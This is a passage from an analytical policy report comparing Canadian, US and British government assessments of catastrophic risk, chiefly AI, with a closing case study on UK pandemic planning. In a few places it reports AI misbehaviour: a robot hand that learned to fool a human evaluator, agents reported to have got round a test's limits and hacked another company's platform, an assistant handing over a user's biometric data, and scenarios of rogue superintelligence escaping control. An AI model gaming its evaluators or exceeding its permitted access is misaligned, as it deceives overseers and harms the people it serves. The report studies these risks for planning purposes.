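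Policy Horizons defines "Artificial intelligence runs wild" as AI developing rapidly and becoming pervasive while society cannot keep up, which is much milder than the loss of control the title suggests. It also discusses biased data, privacy, manipulation, and the electricity and water that AI consumes. It warns that AI might exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but does not say whether a person would be directing it. One respondent could therefore have rated the disruption's likelihood 5 because chatbots were spreading quickly, while another rated it 1 because a machine escaping its operators seemed far-fetched.

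### What an average can tell a planner

A survey like this is an inexpensive way to compare subjects that have no common data. It can ask 500 people whether a collapse of democracy or an AI disaster worries them more, even though past cases of each can't be counted on one scale. Averaging the answers also limits the influence of any one person's particular fear. AI's sixth place gave a senior official in 2024 a good reason to ask who in the department was working on it.

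Unlike the British bands, the Canadian scale had no percentages attached and ran only from "low" to "high", so its scores are not probabilities. A 4 might mean a 30% chance to one respondent and an 80% chance to another. Planners can use the results to choose subjects for further study, but not to work out how much to spend on each.

An average also hides disagreement. A disruption averages 3 if every respondent rates it 3, but also if half rate it 1 and half rate it 5. In the second case, a planner should find out what the alarmed half knows or believes. This matters especially for AI, because experts disagree widely about it. The published averages do not show how far respondents disagreed or whether those who knew most about AI were more worried than the rest.

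The average dates have the same weakness. If one respondent expects a disruption next year and another answers "ten or more", their average is about five and a half years, which neither believes. Policy Horizons reports that no disruption had an average date within two years or beyond ten, but averaging would tend to produce that result whatever individual respondents thought. The average date of 2030 for AI is therefore weak evidence that many respondents expected the disruption around then.

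Small differences in rank probably mean little too. If the 500 people were a random sample and their scores typically varied by about one point, chance alone could move each average by about 0.09 in either direction, perhaps enough to swap two adjacent disruptions. But they were not a random sample, and asking 5,000 similar people would reduce the effect of chance without correcting any blind spots they shared.

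Policy Horizons recognised that people sometimes judge a high-impact event improbable because it is too hard to imagine. Its analysts picked out eight "underanticipated" disruptions that they thought deserved more attention than the survey results suggested, including world war, civil war in the United States and the failure of antibiotics. This is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because the analysts treated low ratings as possible mistakes. It could not show whether people underrate loss of control over AI, though, because none of the 35 disruptions in the survey describes it.

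Respondents also considered seven of the disruptions and, for each, chose two others that it would make more likely. From the answers, Policy Horizons identified six closely connected disruptions, including AI, that could together create a "perfect storm", and argued that these connections make each of the six even more probable. This does not follow, because respondents who expected AI to flood the internet with falsehoods may already have allowed for that when they rated the likelihood of each disruption, in which case the argument counts the same effect twice. Respondents also had to choose two links for each disruption, however weak, and the question did not measure how strong the links were.

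Repeating the survey would at least show whether opinion was changing. The federal publications catalogue lists Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the horizon* as an annual report, but in June 2026 the catalogue still held only the 2024 edition.

### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

Canadian intelligence analysts had already warned that AI was likely to make unexpected leaps in capability, "leading to moments of strategic surprise", which surveys of opinion tend to miss. The warning appeared in the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), marked for official use only, from the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet.

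On 26 March 2025, the same department and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what was said but not who said it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota that CIGI published in 2026, describes the workshop's scenarios and discussion.

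Like the British team, they built their scenarios by combining uncertainties. They used five possible levels of AI capability in 2030, two levels of human control, and three possibilities for the number of developers at the frontier, which makes 30 combinations. They chose mostly extreme ones because they thought governments were neglecting those. They also left out any scenario in which AI stays at roughly human level. They argue that once such a system exists, many copies could work in parallel at high speed and soon produce artificial superintelligence (ASI).

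| Scenario for 2030 | AI capability | Who controls the AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Its users, across many companies and countries | Misuse as AI spreads |
| Precarious Precipice | Expert tasks lasting hours or days, but short of AGI | Mostly its users, across many companies and countries | People gradually lose their say in decisions, or AI suddenly leaps ahead |
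| Hypercompetition | ASI | Two or more rival companies or governments | War between them |
| Hyperpower | ASI | One company or government | Permanent tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | Nobody | Human extinction or disempowerment |

Three of the five scenarios assume superintelligence by 2030, but that proportion reflects how Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios, not how likely they think superintelligence is. They consider it highly unrealistic that people could control such a system by then. They included two scenarios in which people do control it because some companies and policymakers hope for this, and to show that it could still end in war or tyranny.

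In the Precarious Precipice scenario, AI agents in 2030 complete coding tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. That forecast now looks slow, because agents in METR's tests had already reached the lower end of that range by February 2026. The millions of humanoid robots in the scenario are still some way off.

Participants received a paper on the scenarios in advance. At the workshop, they discussed seven versions of them in groups, because the organisers had split Hypercompetition into one version with rival companies and one with rival states, and Hyperpower into one under American control and one under Chinese control. They took the level of AI as given and discussed what it would mean for national security and what governments could do. Staff from Policy Horizons led two of the groups. Everyone then met to compare conclusions.

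### What the participants reported

Participants who discussed AI Stall concluded that the spread of existing systems would transform national security even if the technology stopped improving. Many services might depend on the same AI, giving an enemy a single target, and security agencies might be too fixed in their routines to notice that attackers had changed their methods. Those who discussed Precarious Precipice warned that if AI runs a power grid or a supply chain for long enough, nobody will remember how to run it by hand. Participants suggested a system for reporting AI incidents modelled on the one in aviation, where crews and engineers report errors so that others can avoid them.

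When discussing companies with superintelligence, participants expected commercial pressure to weaken safety and governments to try to nationalise the technology. With two rival states, they feared that one would misjudge the other's strength and attack first. They thought export controls were necessary but could increase the tension. In the scenario of a single American superintelligence, some participants pointed out that a rival might launch a nuclear strike before the gap grew too wide, and that it might do so merely because it believed the Americans had succeeded.

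Participants discussed Chinese control in less depth. They identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Several were reassured that the United States is Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some replied that Canada should hope to be on the Americans' good side. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fifteen months later showed that allies can lose access even to systems far short of superintelligence.

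Participants who considered the rogue superintelligence scenario expected events to move much faster than officials could make decisions. They discussed destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. More practical suggestions included networks not connected to the internet, stockpiles, paper-based backups and trained volunteers. One participant compared these to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams, because the same preparations would be useful in many other disasters.

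In the closing session, participants described gaps that did not depend on any one scenario. They wanted measurable warning signs with a planned response for each, protection for whistleblowers, and faster policymaking. One proposed a permanent "AI mission office", and others wanted the government to designate some AI laboratories as critical infrastructure so that the laboratories could share security information. Several said they had never before seen people from such different fields discuss these subjects together.

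The workshop's hosts chose the participants, who had only a day and took no vote, so the discussion is no better than the survey as evidence of how likely these scenarios are. But it includes the participants' reasons. For example, a defence planner can check the argument that a perceived lead in AI might provoke a first strike, and can prepare for that possibility. An average score of 3.8 for "world war" would not explain how a war might start.

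### Preparing for every scenario at once

Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments should start preparing now because human-level or superhuman AI could arrive within five years. They argue that even a 5% chance of this would make it irresponsible to have no plan. The argument is persuasive for preparations that need few resources, such as deciding who can disconnect a government network.

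Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their proposals into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The no-regrets measures include better cyber defences and incident monitoring. The bets include an international power to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it. A government would normally carry out the first group and only prepare the second, but they suggest that it may have to carry out both as soon as possible. They describe the costs as relatively modest.

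This is the weakest part of their case. Preventing superintelligence everywhere would require the United States and China to accept limits on their most valuable companies, which both would consider a significant sacrifice. Some of the bets also conflict. For AI Stall, they propose removing regulatory obstacles so that businesses adopt AI faster, but for the Precarious Precipice they propose international limits, if needed, on how much of society countries automate. A government cannot fully pursue both, and without an estimate of how likely each scenario is, it has little basis for choosing between them. A survey of well-informed people, with percentages and the spread of answers, would have helped.

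Canadian companies are unlikely to build the most powerful AI systems, so Canada has little control over how those systems are developed. Planning is still worthwhile, as the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) argues. An AI agent built in California could attack a hospital in Calgary, and the hospital's backup systems are a Canadian responsibility.

### The National Risk Profile

The National Risk Profile, which Public Safety Canada first published on 11 May 2023, is closer in purpose to deciding which backups the country needs. *The First Public Report of the National Risk Profile* covers earthquakes, wildland fires and floods, the country's three costliest hazards. It also has a chapter on how a pandemic would hamper the response to them, but it does not assess pandemics as a separate hazard.

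The profile does not assess AI as a hazard, and the ministry has not named it among the hazards it plans to add. The second round of work covers extreme heat, hurricanes and space weather. Public Safety Canada's *Backgrounder* on the profile's future says that later rounds will extend to accidents and malicious acts, such as chemical leaks and cyber attacks. An AI-assisted attack could therefore enter the profile as a cyber attack, much as AI entered the British register.

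That may take a long time. According to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024), the second round was already under way in March 2024. The government catalogue lists the department's *National risk profile* (2023) as appearing every two years, but in April 2026 the catalogue still held only the first issue.

The delay is a pity because the profile's method would suit some of the workshop's findings. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile*, an online summary, describes two linked assessments. In one, experts take a realistic disaster scenario and estimate its likelihood and effects on people, property, the environment and the economy. In the other, they compare the country's current ability to cope, in areas such as public alerts and evacuation, with the level it should reach. Even without estimating how likely a runaway AI agent is, officials could assess whether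 hospitals could work for a week without their networks. Neither the survey nor the workshop measured readiness this way.

According to Public Safety Canada, the profile is not a policy document and proposes no funding, even for the hazards it covers. The online summary lists federal spending beside each hazard, including C$170 million for a satellite system to monitor wildfires and C$346.1 million to train 1,000 firefighters and buy equipment. Both sums come from the 2022 budget, and the profile was not published until 2023. Ministers may have seen early findings privately, but the published profile cannot have prompted that spending.

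### What followed

After the survey, Policy Horizons Canada led a project on AI with other departments. Its first result was *Foresight on AI: Policy Considerations*. In February 2026 Policy Horizons published four scenarios about AI in public spaces, relationships, institutions and work, also under the title *Foresight on AI*. It gave them no likelihoods and illustrated them with comics, letters and invented news. In one comic, a family's AI assistant gets a discount on a pizza by handing over the father's biometric data. In a news item, a faulty software update shuts down more than a million robots, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

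The pizza comic is a good illustration of an agent that carries out an instruction in a way its owner never wanted, and emergency planners could use the robot shutdown as a worst-case scenario. But none of the four futures includes superintelligence or an AI system that people cannot stop, although Policy Horizons staff knew about those possibilities from helping to run the Ottawa workshop eleven months earlier. The two sets of scenarios serve different readers, since a housing official has more use for a story about an algorithm that rejects tenants than for one about a rogue superintelligence. But an official who read only the foresight unit's scenarios would miss the dangers that most worried the people at the workshop.

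The survey had drawn some political attention when it came out. In the New Democratic Party's *Disruptions on the Horizons Report Gives Us a Guide* (2024), one of the party's members of Parliament called it "a fascinating thought experiment". That description is fair, because Policy Horizons invited readers to consider who should prepare for each disruption but did not assign any of them to a department, whereas the British government assigns acute risks to departments.

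In August 2026, the Network for Strategic Analysis cited the workshop as a reason for Canada to prepare for superintelligence, and reported that more than 30 MPs and senators from different parties had called it a national security priority. The Network attributed the call to prepare within five years to the exercise that the Privy Council Office had co-hosted, which makes the conclusion sound more official than it is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote the workshop report, and CIGI states that the opinions in it are theirs.

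In June 2026 the federal cyber security authority urged organisations across Canada to strengthen their defences against risks from frontier AI (Singh, 2026, *Canadian Cyber Centre calls for stronger defences amid growing frontier AI risks*). Workshop participants had asked for better cyber defences, but so had security agencies elsewhere, so the timing is not enough to link the workshop to the authority's call. As in Singapore, any influence through private advice would be hard for outsiders to see. The participants' more unusual requests, such as an AI mission office or a planned response to each warning sign, would be a better test of the workshop's influence, because a government is less likely to adopt them by coincidence.

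## United States: a catastrophic risk assessment required by law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022 as part of a much larger defence act, required the US government to assess the risk of a global catastrophe. The researchers who carried out the assessment wrote a chapter on AI. In Canada, by contrast, officials choose which hazards go into the National Risk Profile, and they have not yet included AI.

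### What Congress ordered

U.S. federal law defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The week-long blackout that British officials rate as catastrophic would meet neither definition.

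Congress's examples of these threats were pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden changes in the climate, and accidental or intentional threats from "emerging technologies". It did not name AI, but the researchers later treated AI as the emerging technology and classed engineered diseases under pandemics.

The secretary of homeland security must coordinate the assessment with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the same department. They must work with senior officials from other agencies, including the FBI, the Treasury and NASA. The secretary had until 23 December 2023 to report to four congressional committees, and must submit a new report every ten years.

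Congress asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, covering both likelihood and consequences. It also asked for estimates for each of the most worrying threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible". That exception lets the department leave out a figure for AI, but it does not apply to the total.

The original Senate bill of June 2022 would have required the president to set up a committee of agencies and submit the assessment, according to the summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The final Act instead gives the job to one department and gives its secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. For example, the secretary can ask the Department of Energy about nuclear weapons, but the Act adds no power to make that department change anything.

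The Act also requires the secretary to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans describe how agencies work together in an emergency. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners have to assume that much of the country's infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments are badly affected or largely out of action, and that the armed forces can't help much, perhaps because they are fighting a war.

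These assumptions are far harsher than those in the British power outage scenario, and they apply whatever the cause. An AI system that disabled power and water networks would fit them as well as an asteroid would. Officials could therefore write the strategy without first deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is.

FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But Congress set no deadline for the annex, so neither of the other deadlines can start until the annex is added. These sections also provide no money.

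### Six threats and very different evidence

The department and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on six threats. It asks the same questions about each threat and considers four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies or governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. An event that killed relatively few people could still count as a catastrophe if it brought down governments.

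| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 m wide: every 100 years; 300 m: every 100,000 years; 3,000 m: every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they occur, but gaps in the record | Constant |
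| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Strong for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
| Severe pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered diseases | Rising |
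| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |

If the yearly chances stay the same, a supereruption has about a 0.2% chance of happening in the 30 years that Congress specified, and a 3 km asteroid impact has about a three-in-a-million chance. Both estimates are based on physical evidence, because astronomers can observe asteroids and calculate their orbits, and geologists can date old eruptions.

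The range for nuclear war is much less useful. It tells a planner little except that experts disagree.

Willis and colleagues are not quite consistent about the trend for AI. They list the risk as increasing and expect it to grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, but they also write that the uncertainties are too large to determine any change with confidence. The first statement is probably more accurate, since AI has continued to become more capable and more widely used.

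### AI as an amplifier

Software has no physical force of its own, so Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. They describe two main ways this could happen. Someone might use AI to deliberately cause a catastrophe, or people might give AI influence over an important system and it then acts against their interests.

They explain the second possibility with a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball. The hand earned a reward whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. This is a specification failure, in which the goal designers give a system does not fully capture what they want.

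AI can also fail on unfamiliar data. Researchers found that face-analysis programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Training data that does not represent the whole population can cause such errors.

Neither example is close to a catastrophe. Willis and colleagues connect such failures to catastrophe by considering what would happen if similar systems had more important jobs. An AI system that advises military commanders might wrongly report a nuclear attack and lead them to retaliate. A government might also strike first because it trusted AI to find all of its enemy's missiles. In finance, a fault in new trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in a single day in 2012, and AI could make such errors too quickly for people to reverse them.

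AI could also help someone design a dangerous molecule, but that person would still have to make it in a laboratory. This is one reason Willis and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that AI's effects on other dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

Willis and colleagues say the likelihood of AI taking control from people over a century is unknowable, but that there is "no compelling evidence" it could happen in the next 30 years. This second claim is their most questionable judgement. A busy reader might easily mistake a lack of evidence that it could happen for evidence that it couldn't. They also say elsewhere that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain, which should rule out confidence in either direction.

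The support for the 30-year judgement is also thin. A footnote cites an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are an illusion. An AI system would not need to be conscious to escape human control, and it could become very capable gradually.

The chapter also became outdated quickly. Willis and colleagues described existing AI as producing results in a single area of thought, such as classifying images, and called takeover scenarios "thought exercises". Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents got round the limits of a test and hacked another company's platform. The incident was evidence that AI systems can act outside their operators' intentions, though it was far from a global catastrophe.

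### Why AI has no number

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not centring their work on probabilities. The first is that there is too little evidence about several of the threats. AI is a new source of catastrophic risk, so there are no past cases to count, and they doubt that even a careful survey of experts would produce a reliable figure. They call the risk deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts cannot agree on how the main causes interact, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them.

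The second reason is that people use probabilities to compare risks, and these six arise in different ways. An asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it, but the danger from AI depends partly on how companies and governments respond, so a warning might change the odds. Willis and colleagues argue that ranking the six by probability would hide more than it revealed.

They instead trace how each catastrophe might unfold, so a reader can see which steps are well understood and where someone could intervene. For example, a commander could be required to confirm a nuclear warning with a separate sensor. The value of this check is clear even if the yearly chance of a false alarm is unknown.

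These are good reasons not to give AI a precise figure, but weaker reasons to leave a range out of the summary. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, compared with 2% in a similar survey in 2019. Another study, with 80 participants, estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, which falls within the Act's 30-year period.

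Willis and colleagues report all these figures in the AI chapter but not in their summary table, which does include the very wide range for nuclear war. Congress had asked for expert estimates, so the table could have included the AI figures too, labelled as opinion.

The argument against doing so is that an official might mistake 5% for a measurement. Many of the 80 participants had studied threats to human survival, so they may have been more worried than other experts. Surveys can still show what people in a position to act believe, and a 2026 survey asked US officials about loss of control.

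Nobody could have calculated a meaningful total risk, because there was no number for AI or pandemics and the range for nuclear war ran from almost nothing to 80%. Willis and colleagues conclude only that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably continue to rise.

### No plan for recovery

Willis and colleagues suggest ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems after release and keeping the ability to undo changes. They also mention pausing development until safety measures are ready. But they list no ways to make a catastrophe less severe, and they call response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible paths to disaster are so uncertain.

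The assessment gives this answer for only one of the six threats, AI. Even for supervolcanoes, which nobody knows how to prevent, it recommends sharing observations and warnings.

It is a poor answer, because officials can plan for consequences without knowing the cause, as their British counterparts do. The annexes that Congress ordered follow the same logic. Willis and colleagues accept this logic elsewhere, writing that stronger civil defence and government capacity would help with many, and possibly all, of the six threats. Nine months later, RAND's European branch advised the British government on how to detect and contain loss-of-control incidents, so researchers in the same organisation evidently thought preparation was possible.

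Willis and colleagues recommend that governments write plans for threats with adequate evidence, such as small asteroids or stronger hurricanes. For threats whose uncertainty nobody can resolve, they recommend testing strategies against a wide variety of scenarios. An official could apply the second recommendation to AI, but only by disregarding the words "not applicable".

### What happened next

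By December 2026, the government had clearly carried out only part of what Congress ordered.

| Duty | Deadline | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on catastrophic risk | 23 December 2023 | RAND published its assessment in October 2024; the date of the department's own report is unclear |
| Estimate the total risk over 30 years | Same report | None in the RAND assessment |
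| Add a strategy to each interagency plan | None | No clear sign of one |
| Test the strategy in an exercise | One year after the annex | No clear sign of one |
| Report on the exercise | One year after the exercise | No clear sign of one |
| Submit a new assessment | December 2033 | Not yet due |

RAND presented the assessment as new in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The Act requires the secretary to report to Congress but does not require publication, so the department may have sent the committees an earlier or fuller report. RAND states that its findings do not necessarily reflect the department's views.

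The missing annexes are harder to judge. In April 2024, FEMA listed interagency plans for prevention, protection, mitigation, and response and recovery, but it withholds the prevention plan and some annexes because they contain sensitive information. Officials could have written the strategy in secret, but complete secrecy would defeat much of its purpose, because the strategy is supposed to involve state governments and charities, which would need to know about it.

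FEMA has also had other problems. In January 2025 the president set up a council to review the agency. A month later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, added federal disaster assistance to its list of high-risk programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* describes growth in the number and complexity of incidents FEMA supports. An agency in this position might well put off a strategy that has no deadline or budget, though there is no direct evidence that this happened.

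No federal spending on AI safety can be traced to the assessment either. The assessment described President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety test results with the government, as a step towards managing the risk. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, three months after the assessment came out.

RAND's companion study, *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, covers public opinion and does not update the assessment. The secretary could order an update at any time, but the law does not require one until December 2033. Its ten-year cycle is much slower than even Britain's cycle for chronic risks.

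### The closure of the Strategic Futures Group

The United States also had a foresight unit, the Strategic Futures Group, which ended abruptly. It belonged to the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The group's main job was to write *Global Trends*, a public report on the next 15 to 20 years that the council had published every four or five years since 1997.

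In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation that ODNI said would cut the office by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. It included closing the group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing "a partisan political agenda". It said that Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* report and found that it broke professional standards of analysis and conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities.

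Breaking professional standards would be a serious fault, but ODNI gave no examples. Disagreeing with the president's priorities is not an analytical fault, since analysts writing about the next 20 years may have to tell a government that its priorities are wrong. Money does not seem to have been the main reason, because ODNI gave separate savings figures for four other bodies it was cutting or merging, but none for the Strategic Futures Group.

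Former officials gave The New York Times a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence analyst, pointed out in his column *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that earlier editions had identified the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration.

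ODNI had once been much more positive about the reports. In a statement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*, it said that American planners used them extensively and that millions of people read them. This is weak evidence of influence because ODNI had reason to praise its own publication, but it makes the claim that the group had neglected its purpose harder to accept without examples.

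The closure had no obvious connection with AI, although the reports had covered AI. The most recent published edition, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in 2021. It treated technology as one of the main forces shaping the future, along with demographics, the environment and economics, according to *NIC’s Global Trends 2040 Report Cites Demographics, Environment, Economics & Technology* (Thropp, 2021). The edition listed runaway AI beside engineered pandemics and nuclear war as a possible threat to human existence, and warned that such events are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. It did not estimate the likelihood of runaway AI or make any department responsible for it.

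### Legal duties and official discretion

Only Congress can repeal the requirement for the assessment due in 2033, so no secretary of homeland security can lawfully cancel it, whereas Gabbard could close the Strategic Futures Group and drop a finished draft by her own decision. The Act also names the official who has to report, so members of the four committees know whom to question if the assessment doesn't arrive.

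So far, though, the informal arrangement has produced reports more reliably. *Global Trends* appeared regularly for more than two decades under presidents of both parties, while the Act has led to one published assessment, which was late. That assessment came out before the change of administration in January 2025, so it is not evidence that a legal duty would protect work a new government disliked.

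The same reorganisation suggests that the protection is limited. Congress had established ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center by law, but ODNI called the center redundant and moved its core functions elsewhere, without saying it was abolishing the center. A future secretary could treat the catastrophic risk assessment similarly, by submitting a short report that met the legal requirements but contained little of use.

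The effect of the duty therefore depends heavily on how Congress writes it. Britain's legal duty to restore electricity has a deadline and a regulator. The American Act sets a date for the assessment but not for the strategy, and it requires no outside body to check whether the strategy would work. If Congress set a date for the annexes and required a public summary of the exercise, outsiders could at least tell whether the assessment had led to a plan.

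## Pandemic planning before Covid-19: what a top-ranked risk entry changed

Governments' risk register entries on AI are too recent to show whether officially listing a danger prepares a country for it. Pandemic influenza is a better test. British officials consistently ranked it as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before Covid-19, and it was in the public register from the first edition in 2008. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) examined what that ranking achieved. The inquiry, which Baroness Hallett chairs, can compel people to hand over documents and give evidence, so the public knows far more about this entry than about most others.

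### A strategy, stockpiles and an exercise

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing described pandemic flu as the government's highest risk. Officials put the worst case at 750,000 deaths and the chance at 3% in any year, because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century. A 3% annual chance comes to about 14% over five years, which would score 4 on today's five-point scale.

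The government had already done a good deal to prepare for this risk. The health department had published a pandemic strategy in 2011, and the country held stockpiles of protective equipment. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation set in the seventh week of a flu pandemic causing 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Officials later drafted emergency legislation and did some planning for how to manage so many deaths.

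It is hard to say how much of this the ranking caused. The strategy followed an independent review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, so a real outbreak probably mattered at least as much. But the strategy and the 2019 risk assessment both assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, or about 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million.

The report on Exercise Cygnus concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient" even for a severe flu pandemic, and it listed 22 detailed lessons. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu without mentioning that conclusion. The ministers asked for work on more radical ways to control transmission and on pandemics with different characteristics, but the board that officials set up the next month left both out of its work plan.

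Hallett found that the ministerial committee never met again and that the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Several witnesses blamed the need to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the board had aimed to finish by early 2018, and a senior official had warned in August 2017 that it lacked resources.

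Research funding was also modest. Between 2009 and January 2020, the government committed about £3.8 million, or roughly £380,000 a year, to studies that researchers could design in advance and start as soon as a new disease appeared.

These failures concerned the scenario officials had chosen, so a faulty assessment cannot explain them. The top ranking helped start the work but was not enough to get it finished.

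### One scenario for every pandemic

The assessment had serious faults too. Before Covid-19, officials used only two worst-case scenarios for human infectious diseases, and only the influenza scenario reached pandemic scale.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; 30 million ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 casualties |
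| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

The health department based the low figures on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which never became a pandemic. Officials gave a figure of 200 deaths, although the department's own expert committee on dangerous pathogens had said in February 2013 that another new disease was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact beyond that.

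The two columns are not comparable because officials left out the effect of any countermeasures for influenza, but assumed in the 2019 scenario for other diseases that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. This difference in assumptions is part of the reason the influenza figure is 4,100 times the other one. Britain could trace contacts only on a small scale, so a disease that spread too fast for the tracers could have killed far more than 200 people.

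Hallett concluded that the low scenario had implied to planners that they did not need to prepare separately for a pandemic other than flu. She accepted that it was rational to assess both influenza and a smaller outbreak like SARS, but said the "fundamental error" was to leave out a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, which SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made foreseeable. There was no obvious reason to exclude it as too unlikely, since the 2019 rules removed only risks with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over one to two years.

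The assessments were also falsely reassuring about planning. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in them that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for this plan and received only an interim plan from 2003 and an internal document about MERS, each written by a public health agency. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

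Officials had a chance to notice the gap in February 2016, when Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases. Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. The exercise led to 12 proposed actions, including a plan to scale up testing and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, but the health department did not assign them to anyone and completed only some. Eight months later, Exercise Cygnus simulated a huge flu outbreak. Nobody in the department or its public health agency combined the two exercises and asked how to slow a new disease that spread as widely as flu.

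### Prevention and side effects

In the 2011 strategy, officials aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks. They thought containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so they planned mainly for its consequences.

Hancock told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong disease. He had inherited the strategy and had an interest in blaming it, but he had been responsible for it for about 18 months when Covid-19 arrived. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, saying that officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic but were right to have a plan in case everything else failed.

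Whitty's distinction is useful because a worst case without countermeasures helps officials estimate how many hospital beds and mortuary places they might need, but not how many lives a larger testing system would save. A department that plans only from that scenario therefore has little reason to pay for a larger system.

Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had raised the problem in October 2013. He wrote to the prime minister that officials used the assessment fairly effectively to respond to emergencies and recover from them, but that their use of it to decide on prevention varied. He raised it twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". In 2017 the board overseeing the new assessment noted that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable but should not make the document less agile.

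Officials also assessed emergencies mostly one at a time. In July 2019 Walport's successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, warned the Cabinet Office that its method did not properly capture how one risk can make another worse. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments, agreed to explore this, but Covid-19 arrived about six months later.

The response to an emergency can be one of those linked risks. Lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. Yet in April 2022 a government board found that the assessments still did not fully cover the risks of such measures. The Treasury had made no economic plan for a pandemic. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said he knew of no Western treasury that had planned for people to stay at home for months.

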